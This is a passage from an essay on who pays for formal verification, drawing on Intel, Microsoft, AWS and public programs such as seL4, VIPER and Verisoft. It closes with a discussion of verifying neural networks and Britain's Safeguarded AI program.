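In 1994 users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to some divisions. Intel could not repair the chips it had already sold, so it offered to replace them and took a charge of $475 million. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), both of Intel, date the company's focus on proofs about arithmetic circuits to this bug.

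A software company can usually distribute a fix at almost no cost per copy, while a chip maker may have to replace the product. Intel's largest published proof project took about 20 person-years, which would cost $2.8 million to $5.1 million at the labor rates implied by seL4's published costs. At that price, a proof pays for itself if it lowers the chance of another $475 million loss by about one percentage point. Not every flaw is this expensive, because chip makers can now work around some errors by updating a processor's microcode.

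AMD, Intel's main competitor, also turned to proof. Before it made its K5 processor, it had J Moore and Matt Kaufmann, who wrote ACL2, work with an AMD engineer to prove that the chip's division program was correct. AMD later hired a specialist, David Russinoff, who used ACL2 on the arithmetic circuits of the Athlon processor and found errors that testing had missed. Other chip designers also used ACL2. *Microcode Verification* describes an ACL2 model of a processor that engineers could also run as a simulator, at about 250,000 microinstructions a second, so it was useful before anyone had proved anything about it.

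### How Intel replaced tests with proofs

Intel's verification of the Core i7 covered much more than division. The processor's execution cluster carries out more than 2,700 microinstructions, the small steps into which a processor breaks each instruction. According to Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, a single operation on two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs. Simulations of the whole chip ran at only two or three cycles a second, so all the simulation Intel did on a large group of servers before making the first chips covered no more than a few minutes of a finished processor's running time.

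Intel used symbolic simulation instead. An ordinary simulator feeds zeros and ones into a circuit, while a symbolic one feeds in letters and calculates a formula for each output. Suppose a circuit adds two single-bit numbers, a and b:

1. The formula for the `sum` output is "exactly one of a and b is 1". The formula for the `carry` output is "both a and b are 1".
2. The specification is that 2 × carry + sum = a + b.
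3. If both inputs are 0, each side of the equation is 0. If one is 1, each side is 1. If both are 1, each side is 2. The circuit is therefore correct for every input.

A tool makes this comparison on the formulas, so one run covers all cases. For multiplication and division, the formulas become too large, so engineers have to split the calculation into steps and verify each one.

The team proved that each microinstruction gives the specified result if the circuit is in a permitted state and receives permitted inputs. They then had to prove that the circuit never leaves the permitted states. This took an invariant with about 800 parts, largely because the chip saves power by switching off whatever it is not using.

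Five to eight people worked on the proofs at any one time. The total of 20 person-years is close to the labor that went into LOCK's design proof and the first seL4 proof, but it was a small part of Intel's project. A new processor design typically takes more than 500 engineers two to three years, so the proofs took at most 2 percent of that labor. For this cluster, the proofs also replaced coverage-driven testing, in which engineers list every interesting case they can think of and try to trigger them all with random inputs. Intel still used simulation early in the design. The verification team was about as large as a normal testing team, or slightly larger.

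Three errors still reached the first chips, fewer than in any other cluster, and Intel corrected them before the design was ready for sale. Full-chip testing had caught two more that the proofs missed. Of these five errors, three came from wrong specifications and two from proofs that the team had not finished in time.

Kaivola and colleagues also explain why verification often looks like a bad investment. If a company adds proofs to a full testing program, the tests find most of the errors and get most of the credit. The proofs have to cover every remaining part of the design to find a few rare errors. Intel's proofs became competitive when they replaced tests, and Airbus also made room for proofs by replacing tests with them. Intel could do this because it had methods and reusable code from earlier processors, beginning with a research project on the Pentium Pro.

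Intel also kept paying for verification. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) reports that comprehensive verification of execution clusters had been standard in virtually all Core processor projects for two decades. After the Spectre and Meltdown disclosures, Intel's engineers used the same tools to look for places where a processor might leak data, and found some that were previously unknown. These accounts come from Intel's own staff and give no savings in dollars, but Intel probably wouldn't have continued for 20 years if the work weren't worth its cost.

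### Microsoft's device drivers

Other companies write device drivers, the software that connects printers, cameras and other devices to Windows. This was a problem for Microsoft because most drivers run inside the operating system's kernel, where a bad one can crash the whole computer, and users blame Windows. *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier* (Ball, Cook and colleagues, 2004) describes how Microsoft Research began the SLAM project in 2000 to check whether drivers follow the rules for using the kernel.

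One such rule is that a driver must not release a lock that it does not hold. (A lock stops two tasks from changing the same data at once.) Consider this fragment of a driver:

```
if x > 0, acquire the lock
do some work that does not change x
if x > 0, release the lock
```

SLAM checks it as follows:

1. It builds a simplified program that tracks only whether the driver holds the lock. This program has no information about x, so either outcome is possible at each test.
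2. It searches every path through the simplified program and finds one that skips the first line but carries out the third, which would break the rule.
3. It asks a theorem prover whether the real driver could follow that path. x would have to be 0 or less at the first test and more than 0 at the second. This is impossible, because x does not change.
4. It adds "x > 0" to the facts that the simplified program tracks and searches again. Both tests now have the same outcome, so no path breaks the rule. Every path through the real driver is also a path through the simplified one, so the real driver obeys the rule too.

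SLAM's process can go on forever, but *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*, the project's retrospective, reports that the tool gave a definite answer more than 96 percent of the time on large classes of drivers.

SLAM found its first real error, in a floppy disk driver, in March 2001. The project nearly stalled in spring 2003, when people in the Windows division disagreed about whether it had succeeded. The team had to show a vice-president how many errors it had found before he approved more staff. By early 2004, six people in the division were working full-time on Static Driver Verifier (SDV), the product based on SLAM.

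During the development of Windows 7, SDV found 270 real errors in 140 drivers, even though Microsoft applied it after all its other tools. Its rules took a lot of work to write, but Microsoft could use each one to check thousands of drivers. Verification experts wrote only 60 of the more than 210 rules in the 2009 version. Other engineers and interns wrote or revised the rest, so Microsoft avoided much of the shortage of specialists that had troubled the NSA.

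SDV proved far less about a driver than seL4's developers proved about their kernel. A printer driver could obey every rule SDV checked and still print the wrong page. SDV also could not handle very large programs or several tasks running at the same time.

Microsoft eventually stopped supporting SDV and, according to its *SDV Deprecation Announcement*, left it out of the driver kit for the 2024 version of Windows in favor of CodeQL, which searches code for patterns that engineers describe in queries. CodeQL works on more kinds of projects, but its queries generally do not prove that errors are absent. Driver developers who replied to the announcement mostly did not mind, because SDV had become hard to run and found fewer errors than it used to. One blamed years of neglect. Private ownership did not prevent the tool's decline, although Microsoft had supported it for about 20 years, longer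 than any of the mission programs or European grants lasted.

### Z3 and Project Everest

Two other results from Microsoft Research have spread well beyond the company. One is Z3, a theorem prover that Leonardo de Moura and Nikolaj Bjørner developed at Microsoft. It determines whether any values can make a formula true, and it handles formulas about whole numbers and arrays. For step 3, SLAM first used Simplify, a prover from the research laboratory of the computer maker DEC, but Simplify's license did not allow Microsoft to release SLAM with it. The SLAM team wrote a replacement and eventually moved to Z3. Microsoft later released Z3 as open-source software. It has also helped public projects such as seL4, whose team used it to show that the kernel's machine code matches the C code.

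The other result is verified cryptographic code from Project Everest, which Microsoft Research, Inria and Carnegie Mellon University started in 2016. The researchers wrote the code in F*, a language with built-in support for proofs, and translated it to C. They proved that it is memory-safe, computes what the cryptographic standard specifies, and avoids certain ways of leaking secrets through timing. Firefox, the Linux kernel and Python now include some of it. Public money paid the Inria researchers who wrote an important part of the code, so Everest is evidence for joint funding rather than private funding alone.

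### Amazon's designs, policies and cryptography

Engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, have used formal methods to check designs since 2011, according to Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015). Fisher and colleagues explain that one-in-a-million events happen every second at AWS's scale, and that testers can't anticipate them all. The engineers described their designs in TLA+, a mathematical language, and ran a model checker on them. Model checking can reveal a faulty design before anyone writes the program, but it does not prove that the finished program follows the design.

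Many engineers found TLA+ hard to learn, so AWS adopted P, a language closer to ordinary programming. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* reports that P exposed several design errors when the company changed its S3 storage service so that customers always read the latest version of their data. In 2023 AWS added a tool that partly checks whether programs follow their design by comparing records from running systems with the P specification.

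Brooker and Desai also report that engineers who modeled the Aurora database found a way to complete a transaction across several machines in 1.5 network round trips instead of 2. They also describe how AWS used the proof assistant HOL Light to verify faster code for RSA, a common form of encryption and digital signature. On one Amazon processor, the new code handled up to 94 percent more operations in the same time. Without a proof, the engineers would have hesitated to install such delicate code. AWS runs the servers itself, so it keeps the savings in processor time. Brooker and Desai call the returns on this investment excellent, but they don't publish what it cost.

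AWS also applies automated reasoning to access policies, the rules that determine who can read a customer's files. Customers don't have to write proofs themselves, because AWS's Zelkova tool turns a policy into a formula and uses a solver to look for a request from outside the company that the policy would allow. If the solver proves that no such request exists, the files are not open to the public.

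Cedar, a policy language that AWS introduced in 2023, also has proofs about the software that interprets its policies. The developers first used Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, and later wrote the specification in Lean. They test the Rust program that customers run against the specification on many inputs, so the proofs do not cover every line of that program. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* names Cloudflare and MongoDB among Cedar's outside users.

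### The Nitro Isolation Engine

The strongest counterexample to the claim is the Nitro Isolation Engine, which AWS made available in June 2026 on all servers with its Graviton5 processor. AWS rents out virtual machines, several of which may share one physical server, so customers need to know that others can't read their data. The engine is a small program that controls every access to a virtual machine's memory. AWS designed it from the start for formal verification and moved decisions such as scheduling into separate software, whose requests the engine must approve.

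Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* reports 330,000 lines of specifications and proofs in Isabelle. Like the seL4 proofs, they cover functional correctness, confidentiality and integrity. One small part specifies that if the engine receives a request to turn on a virtual processor that is already running, it must return the error code `AlreadyOn` and leave everything else unchanged.

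The proof of AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine is not yet complete. AWS announced in 2025 that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations" (Mulligan, *Nitro Isolation Engine*). But in 2026 Chong, Dockins and colleagues list a narrower set of verified operations, including the core ones that create, run and remove virtual machines, and they still plan to cover the management of attached devices. The proofs also assume that the hardware and the Rust compiler are correct (Saidi, *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*).

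Even so, this is very close to the clearest counterexample to the claim, which would be a proof of landmark strength that a company paid for from the start. The only remaining test is whether AWS maintains the proofs. Saidi promises that AWS will update them as it adds features and will let outsiders inspect them. They grew from about 260,000 lines to 330,000 between December 2025 and June 2026, so AWS was still investing after the announcement. But the engine has been on general sale for only about six months, and seL4's troubles began years after its proof.

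AWS is also expanding its verification work. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) describes how the company verifies some parts of the engine with Verus, a more automated tool for Rust programs. Amazon Science's *BenchProofer* (2026) presents an open-source tool that turns existing test suites into verification tasks. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) announced a combination of AI and automated reasoning that finds and fixes errors in open-source software. AI companies have also started to pay for proofs, as in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), which covers 123 open-source libraries.

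### Where the tools and ideas came from

Nearly all of these companies relied on academic work, much of it publicly funded, but they also used tools that other companies had paid for.

| Company work | Foundations from companies | Foundations from universities and public institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's execution clusters | proofs from earlier Intel chips | Voss, a circuit verification system |
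| AMD's arithmetic proofs | | ACL2 |
| Static Driver Verifier | Simplify, Z3 | OCaml, the CUDD library, predicate abstraction |
| Amazon's design checks | TLA+, P | theory of model checking |
| Nitro Isolation Engine | Amazon's own proof library | Isabelle, separation logic, the example of seL4 |

SLAM shows how extensive this dependence can be. The team wrote most of it in OCaml, a programming language from Inria, and used the CUDD library from the University of Colorado to store logical formulas compactly. Doctoral students from several American universities built parts of it as summer interns. SLAM creates its simplified programs using predicate abstraction, which Susanne Graf and Hassen Saïdi had introduced using PVS, the proof assistant that NASA helped fund. Ball and colleagues acknowledge these contributions.

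At Amazon, Mulligan also credits earlier systems, namely seL4, CertiKOS and SeKVM. Columbia Engineering (2021) had presented SeKVM, which isolates virtual machines, as the first formally verified system for cloud computing. Amazon announced its proof 16 years after the first seL4 proof, so it already knew that verifying a kernel was possible and roughly how large the proof would be.

Companies also benefited from steady improvements in shared tools. Fisher and colleagues describe an experiment with programs that solve logical formulas, which much automatic proof relies on. On the same 2011 computer, the best solver from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 problems, while the best from 2011 took 40 seconds. Researchers from around the world competed each year to produce the fastest solver, so no single company had to pay for the 25-fold gain.

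The Spin model checker is a partial exception to this reliance on public money. Gerard Holzmann began the work that led to Spin in 1980 at Bell Labs, where he wanted to find errors in the rules that telephone equipment uses to communicate. But Bell Labs' owner, AT&T, was then a regulated monopoly, and its telephone customers paid for much of the laboratory's research through their bills. The money was private, but like block funding, it could support long-term research. Microsoft Research was closer to an ordinary company department. It had no tenure and reviewed its researchers every year, partly on their contributions to Microsoft, but it still supported SLAM for two years before Microsoft set up a product team.

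Almost every product of modern computing depends on some publicly funded research, so this dependence doesn't show that strong verification needs government money. Intel maintained its proofs for two decades with its own money, and AWS is paying for a proof comparable to seL4's, so markets can sustain strong verification. The evidence does support a narrower claim, that public money was important for general tools such as Isabelle and ACL2 and for the first proof of a realistic kernel. Companies sometimes create general tools too, such as Z3 and TLA+.

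### When companies paid

Companies were most willing to pay for verification when they could use the same proof or rule many times. Intel sells millions of copies of one design, Microsoft checked each rule on thousands of drivers, and AWS runs the same isolation engine on every Graviton5 server. Expensive failures also made companies more willing to pay, especially Intel, whose managers had learned from the Pentium bug how much one arithmetic error could cost.

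In most cases the property was also narrow, or a tool automated most of the work. SDV needed only a driver's ordinary build files, and Zelkova's users write no proofs. The Core i7 team started with precise written descriptions of many instructions, whereas engineers verifying a new kind of program usually have to work out what it should do.

The proof of the Nitro Isolation Engine is broad and took substantial manual work, but AWS can collect the benefit itself. AWS already had the customers and the servers, whereas BedRock Systems had to persuade cloud companies to pay extra for its verified hypervisor. InfoQ (2026) reports that Graviton5 also made some customers' programs considerably faster, so AWS could sell the proof as part of a computer that people already wanted to rent for its speed.

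## What the cases have in common, and whether markets supply too little verification

Intel and Amazon maintain proofs that they funded. In most of the other main cases, one organization funded the original work and another maintains the result.

| Case | Payer and type of funding | Amount | Years | Early user | Who maintains it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCK | NSA, contract | $23 million | 1987–1992 | US military email | not public |
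| PVS | NASA and others, research contracts | total not public | from about 1992 | Rockwell Collins | NASA and other users (the library) |
| Atelier B | RATP, SNCF and INRETS, tied to procurement | €3 million for the tool | 1993–1998 | Paris Métro Line 14 | ClearSy |
| Astrée | French institutes, permanent jobs | not public | 2001–2004 | Airbus | AbsInt |
| seL4, first proof | Australian government, block funding | $3 million to $6 million | 2004–2009 | DARPA's test vehicles | seL4 Foundation, Proofcraft, UNSW |
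| CompCert, 2009 version | Inria and ANR, permanent jobs and grants | 3 person-years | 2005–2009 | Airbus, in trials | Inria and AbsInt |
| DEPLOY | EU and companies, consortium | €18 million | 2008–2012 | Siemens | Systerel and universities (Rodin) |
| HACMS | DARPA, mission program | $103 million | 2012–2017 | Boeing's test helicopter | nobody as a whole |
| DeepSpec | NSF, academic grant | $10 million | 2015–2021 | researchers and students | separate research groups |
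| Core i7 proofs | Intel, own budget | 20 person-years | by 2009 | Intel | Intel |
| Nitro Isolation Engine | Amazon, own budget | not public | announced 2025 | cloud customers | Amazon |

Larger budgets did not bring longer-lasting results. Atelier B and the first seL4 proof cost a few million each and still have maintainers, while HACMS left no product maintained by a single organization. The budgets are not directly comparable, though, because DARPA's HACMS budget also paid for vehicles and for attacks on them.

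The early users have more in common. Most were public bodies, their suppliers, or companies that needed a regulator's approval, while Intel and Amazon did verification for their own use.

### Why companies spend too little on research

The economists Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962) made the classic case for public research funding. Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* treats research as the production of information and gives three reasons why companies do too little of it.

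1. Research is risky, and nobody can fully insure it, because a researcher with insurance against failure has less reason to succeed. A large corporation with many small projects can act as its own insurer, but only imperfectly.
2. Information is expensive to produce and cheap to copy, so its producer collects only part of its value. Selling it is also awkward, because a buyer can't judge what it is worth without seeing it, and then has it for free.
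3. One more user costs almost nothing. The ideal price is therefore zero, at which the producer earns nothing, and any higher price keeps some people from using the information.

Arrow expects the shortfall to be worst in basic research, whose results mainly feed into other research. Proof assistants have the same problem. Isabelle's developers could not have charged Amazon in advance for a cloud product that nobody had imagined. According to the abstract of Nelson's later reflections, basic research makes possible an unpredictable but often large range of inventions, so its results should be public. Restricting their use can hold back later work, as when the license for the Simplify prover prevented Microsoft from releasing SLAM.

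Isabelle and the open-source seL4 kernel are public goods, because many people can use them at once and it is hard to exclude those who don't pay. Intel's proofs are not, because their benefit goes into chips that Intel sells. The public-good argument therefore supports public money for tools and shared components much more than for verification in general.

In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), Nelson stands by most of his old paper but now finds "market failure" an incomplete explanation. Universities and public laboratories have their own purposes and ways of working, and did not arise just because markets worked badly. The history of Coq fits this view, since Inria supported it for about 20 years before Leroy used it to build a compiler.

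### Harm to others and buyers who cannot judge

Security adds two more problems. The first is that the people who could prevent a failure often don't suffer from it. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) compares countries by who bore the loss when a customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal. American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. Banks in those three countries became careless and had much more fraud than American banks, even though they spent more on security.

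Buyers also can't tell secure software from insecure software. Anderson borrows an argument about used cars from the economist George Akerlof. Suppose sellers offer 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will pay the average, $2,000. At that price the owners of good cars won't sell, so only lemons remain and the price falls to $1,000. In the same way, a company that spends more on security can't charge more if customers can't see the difference.

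*Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation*, a 2010 blog post, objects that sellers of security know as little as buyers do. This is a fair point about much security software, but a seller with a proof does know something about the product, and a customer can rerun the proof checker without trusting the seller. The customer must still understand the specification, and few can.

These arguments show that markets supply too little security, but not necessarily too little proof, since companies could test more instead. Anderson thinks incentives matter more than technical methods, but he also gives a reason to doubt that testing is enough. Suppose a large program has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, or 1 percent,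 and so has probably missed the attacker's bug. (Anderson gives 100,000 and 10 percent, apparently an arithmetic slip.) He suggests making the critical part of a system small enough that all its bugs can be found, and seL4 and Amazon's isolation engine take this approach.

### A proof that no single firm would buy

Suppose 20 firms build products on the same 10,000-line open-source component. In 2016 microkerneldude estimated that verified software cost two to three times as much as ordinary software. The other figures in this example are invented. If the component costs $400 a line with a proof and $150 without, the proof adds $2.5 million. Maintaining the proof for ten years takes half a person-year annually, which adds $1 million at $200,000 per person-year and brings the proof's total cost to $3.5 million.

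1. Without the proof, there is a 10 percent chance of a serious flaw. It would cost each firm $2 million and each firm's customers $3 million. The proof removes this risk.
2. Each firm therefore saves $0.2 million on average, so none will pay $3.5 million.
3. Together the firms save $4 million, so they would gain by sharing the cost. But any firm can stay out and still use the component. If three do, the other 17 save only $3.4 million and the plan fails.
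4. Firms and customers together save $10 million, nearly three times the cost.

If firms had to compensate their customers, each would save $0.5 million, and seven firms together could cover the cost of the proof. A single firm with 18 times the usual losses at stake would pay for it alone, much as Amazon did. But if the chance of a flaw were only 3 percent, the total saving would be $3 million and the proof would not be worth buying, so a market failure doesn't justify every proof.

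### Whether public money adds anything

Public money may replace private money instead of adding to it. The Cato Institute (2020), a think tank that favors small government, also points out that some advocates of public research have stood to gain from it. Vannevar Bush, who argued for it to the US government in 1945, feared losing the scientists he had recruited during the war. Many advocates of verification funding have also received such funding, but this doesn't make their argument wrong.

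Tassey (2005), in *Underinvestment in Public Good Technologies*, complains that economists seldom measure the size of the shortfall. There is better evidence on whether public funding displaces private research. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen used changes in defense spending to estimate that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research in OECD countries led to roughly 5 percent more privately funded research in the same industry. This average may not apply to verification, where experts are scarce and an agency that hires them leaves fewer for companies. Over a longer period, public projects also train people whom companies hire. Amazon, for example, hired several of NASA's researchers.

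How much the public funding added varied widely between the cases. It probably added a lot for seL4, because customers were already buying a related kernel that was unverified, and for CompCert, which began without a company partner. It added less for Atelier B, since GEC Alsthom had its own tools. The NSA's Tokeneer project did little for the market. *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK*, by Cliff Jones and Praxis co-founder Martyn Thomas (2020), reports that it led neither to sales of the SPARK tools nor to more NSA projects.

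### Liability, standards and procurement

Governments can also increase demand for proofs without giving grants, for example by making suppliers responsible for their errors. A customer can do the same by contract. Praxis agreed to repair major faults in CDIS, an information system for London's air traffic controllers, free for five years, although the contract was worth more than the company's annual turnover. Its engineers had written a formal specification while preparing their bid and asked the customer more than 100 questions about it. Jones and Thomas report that the system failed so rarely that the customer's staff needed retraining in how to restart it.

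Regulators can also require proof, but this is expensive if the software has already been written. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, the regulator required formal verification of about 100,000 lines of protection software that an American company had written without a formal specification. The work lasted from 1989 to 1993, involved more than 80 people at its peak and cost £7 million, largely because the team had to translate the design documents into mathematics by hand.

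Some buyers fear setting a precedent. Britain's air traffic service bought its iFACTS system even though someone had objected at an earlier meeting that if the regulator received proofs once, it might always ask for them.

How well a standard works also depends on who checks compliance. Anderson points out that the government did its own Orange Book evaluations, while under the Common Criteria manufacturers pay the evaluators and can look for a lenient one. Procurement works only if there are enough orders, and Digital canceled its VAX kernel when it did not expect enough.

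How a government pays also matters. In a comment on Arrow's paper, Charles Hitch recalled that the US Army Air Corps had bought whichever aircraft won a flying competition, while the later Air Force chose among drawings and then reimbursed the winner's costs. Hitch thought the newer method encouraged optimistic promises. DARPA paid for HACMS as the work went along, but its Red Team tested working vehicles, which kept some of the discipline of the flying competitions.

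Grants and demand work best together, because liability, standards and procurement create demand but don't quickly create tools or experts. If governments had required proofs of code in the early 1980s, suppliers would have had to share fewer than 200 trained specialists.

### VIPER and the meaning of "proved"

The cases in the table are mostly ones that people remember. None of them came from Britain's Alvey program, for example, which started 210 computing projects between 1983 and 1987, some of them in formal methods, and spent £350 million at 1982 prices.

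VIPER, a British microprocessor, was a well-known disappointment. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a defense laboratory, designed it in the 1980s for systems in which a fault could kill people. A 1988 advertisement claimed it was the first microprocessor on the market with both a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it". That April, a defense minister told Parliament that he expected to see it in critical military equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988).

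NASA commissioned a review of the proof. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, found that the laboratory had described the chip at four levels, from the effect of each instruction down to the logic gates, but had not connected them:

- **Instructions to major steps.** A designer's handwritten proof was invalid because the description of the steps contained errors. Avra Cohn of Cambridge University discovered them during six months of work on a machine-checked proof.
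- **Instructions to the block diagram.** The team then decided to bypass the major steps, so Cohn tried to connect the instructions directly to a diagram of the chip's main parts. She stopped before the end because resources were limited, her proof assistant lacked a library of facts about strings of bits, and the rest might have required intimate knowledge of the design.
- **Block diagram to gates.** The laboratory relied on simulation and never proved that its tests covered every case.

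The specification was also incomplete. It defined addition as an operation on strings of bits and never related it to positive and negative numbers, so a programmer could not use it to prove that a program added such numbers correctly.

Brock and Hunt concluded that VIPER had not been formally verified. John Kershaw, the project's leader, replied in a foreword that informal argument, simulation and testing gave him confidence in the chip. He agreed that, strictly, nobody can claim a mathematical proof of a physical device. MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, saw a fundamental disagreement about the meaning of "proof". That describes the debate about physical devices, but Brock and Hunt mainly objected that several steps of the proof were missing.

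In May 1991 a minister said that no one had found an error in VIPER's design, but that the ministry did not use the chip in any safety-critical system (Hansard, 1991). He would not say more because of legal proceedings. By June, Charter Technologies, which had offered development tools for the chip, was in liquidation (Hansard, 1991). Customers had been unable to judge for themselves the claim that the chip was "proved", and it took publicly funded experts to examine it.

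Processor proofs have since become easier. The University of Oxford reports that its verification of CHERIoT-Ibex, a security-focused processor, began as an undergraduate project and continued with public funding. The chip organization lowRISC later applied the same approach to Ibex, a widely used processor.

### Verisoft

Germany's Verisoft aimed to verify whole computer systems, from the hardware to the applications, about a decade before DeepSpec. The federal research ministry planned an eight-year project and approved the first four years, from July 2003 to June 2007, according to DFKI, a German AI research center that took part. Project slides titled *Verifying the entire hardware of distributed real time* give the funding as €3.5 million a year, or €14 million over the four years if it stayed constant. BMW, Infineon and T-Systems were among the partners. The ministry then funded a three-year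 successor, described in the University of Freiburg's *Verisoft XT*.

Verisoft's successor project worked on Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running virtual machines. *Verifying the Microsoft Hyper-V Hypervisor with VCC* (Leinenbach and Santen, 2009) explains that this work helped drive the development of VCC, a Microsoft tool for verifying C programs. Verisoft contributed to tools and gave researchers experience, but there is little public sign that anyone still maintains its verified systems or sells a product based on them.

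Germany has since resumed public funding for this kind of work. In *Cybersecurity of Complex Systems*, Cyberagentur announces about €42 million over four years for verified computing. About €9.15 million of it goes to PROTECT, a DFKI-coordinated project running from December 2024 to December 2028.

Companies abandon formal methods too. From 1981 to 1993, IBM paid Oxford University to help it specify parts of CICS, a transaction system for banks and shops, in the Z notation. The work reduced late errors and won a national award in 1992. When some of the participants met in 2011, they found little trace of Z at the IBM laboratory. Jones and Thomas blame the loss of supportive engineers and managers.

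### Tools, customers and upkeep

Long-lived results needed slow money for tools and people, a customer who demanded proof, and upkeep afterwards.

| Case | Slow money | Demanding customer | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelier B | yes | RATP | yes |
| Astrée | yes | Airbus | yes |
| CompCert | yes | late, through aviation rules | yes |
| seL4 | yes | late | insecure |
| HACMS | relied on earlier work | DARPA, for the demonstration | no |
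| DEPLOY | a series of short grants | no | insecure |
| DeepSpec | one grant and earlier work | no | in parts |
| VIPER | too little for the proof | expected, but never came | no |
| Verisoft | about seven years | no | no |
| Intel and Amazon | relied partly on universities | themselves | yes |

Upkeep is the element most often missing: it is absent, partial or insecure in six of the ten rows, while a demanding customer never appeared in four. VIPER and Verisoft lacked users as well as maintainers, so paying to maintain their proofs would have achieved little. The lack of upkeep is a clearer problem for seL4 and Rodin, which had users who did not have to pay.

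Whether a proof is worth its price depends on how much assurance the customer needs. Microkerneldude quotes an estimate by Green Hills, a maker of high-assurance software, that a conventional high-assurance kernel cost about $1,000 a line. A proof at $400 a line is a bargain for a customer who must have that level of assurance, but needlessly expensive for one who would accept ordinary software. Customers who need high assurance also have a reason to pay for upkeep, as the users of Atelier B and Astrée do.

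Arrow's point about risk hardly applies to upkeep, since everyone knows that proofs will need repair. The problem is that upkeep benefits all users, while research funders prefer new results. Interruptions in funding are also harmful. NICTA's *Proof Engineering* (2015) describes a collection of about 500,000 lines of proof with 22,000 stated lemmas, the smaller theorems on which larger ones depend. The paper describes learning Isabelle as easy and navigating this "proof jungle" as hard. If the people who know the proofs leave, a later grant can't immediately replace them.

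The sums are small for defense research. Five full-time maintainers would cost about $0.7 million to $1.3 million a year at the labor rates implied by seL4's published costs, so the HACMS budget would have paid them for at least 80 years.

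## Public money for verifying AI compared with the earlier programs

Since 2024, governments have started several programs that fund formal proof, and most of them involve AI. Some of the money is for AI-assisted verification of ordinary software, such as a kernel or a firewall. Verifying AI systems instead means proving something about a trained model or a larger system that contains one. A government could spend heavily on AI-assisted verification and learn nothing about whether any model is safe.

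### What researchers can prove about a neural network

A neural network consists of arithmetic, so in principle a tool can analyze it like any other program. The absolute-value function, for example, is a tiny network with two "neurons", each of which passes on a positive number and turns a negative one into zero:

```
a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, −x)
output = a + b
```

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the specification is that the output never exceeds 1.5.

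1. An analyzer that tracks ranges finds that a and b each lie between 0 and 1. It concludes that the output lies between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove the specification.
2. The analyzer then splits the problem into cases. If x is 0 or more, b is 0, so the output lies between 0 and 1.
3. If x is negative, a is 0, and the output again lies between 0 and 1. The specification therefore holds in both cases.

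Each extra neuron can double the number of cases a verifier may have to check, so a network with 300 neurons could in theory require more cases than there are atoms in the observable universe. Good tools avoid checking most of these cases separately, but large language models have vastly more neurons.

Proofs of this kind cover bounded properties, such as "a small change in brightness never changes how the network classifies this picture" or "the controller never commands an acceleration above a set limit".

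For networks that control machines, Nora Ammann recommends a different technique in *Safeguarded AI*: neural certificates, which are hard to find but much easier to check. For example, a tool might prove that whenever a drone is within 10 meters of its set height, the network's next correction cuts the error to at most 90 percent of its previous size. A drone that starts within 10 meters will then stay within 10 meters, and after 22 corrections it will be less than 1 meter off, because 10 × 0.9²² is about 0.98.

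The certificate here is the size of the error, which falls at every step. A real drone also has a speed, and its error may grow for a moment while it slows down and turns back, so researchers train a second network to calculate a different number that always falls. The training may go wrong, but a separate checker tests the result. Leroy divided the work in the same way for register assignment in CompCert.

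Such a proof is about a mathematical model of the drone. If the wind is stronger than the model allows, the drone can leave its band even though the proof is correct.

Engineers can also leave the network unproved and verify what surrounds it. Ammann describes systems in which a backup controller takes over if a monitor detects that the main controller is heading toward an unsafe state. Engineers have to prove that the monitor acts early enough and that the backup is safe, but the network in the main controller can be as complicated as they like. HACMS protected its helicopter from an unverified Linux partition in a similar way.

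### Why nobody can specify a general model

For the drone, "safe" means staying within 10 meters of a given height. Nobody has a comparable definition for a model that answers any question and acts on people's behalf. A rule such as "never help anyone make a weapon" depends on what words mean and what people will do with the model's answers, and neither appears in the network's arithmetic. For example, the same chemistry answer could help a student or a poisoner.

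Researchers could prove smaller properties of such a model, such as that replacing one word in a question with a synonym never changes the answer. But a model that gave everyone the same harmful answer would also have that property.

Ammann suggests specifications such as a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would happen if the AI did nothing. This could work for a power grid, where engineers agree on what a blackout is and have good models of the equipment. For a general assistant, someone would have to define harm and model the assistant's users. Ammann also treats the acceptable level of risk as a choice for the people affected, and her program includes research on how groups with different preferences could make that choice.

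### Britain's original plan

Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program at ARIA, the British agency for high-risk research. It began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027. The original plan avoided the problem of specifying a general model by giving a powerful AI one well-defined task, such as balancing an energy grid, and requiring it to prove that its solution met a specification. A "gatekeeper" would let through only solutions whose proofs passed a check. ARIA hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only in this way.

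ARIA divided the work into tools, machine learning and applications. For machine learning, ARIA (2025) planned to give one organization £18 million, nearly a third of the program's budget. Up to five teams received funding for three and a half months to write full proposals. The winner had to be a non-profit with strong security, and ARIA made the money conditional on governance that would keep it working for "humanity at large". The winner was to work from the start of 2026 through the end of 2027.

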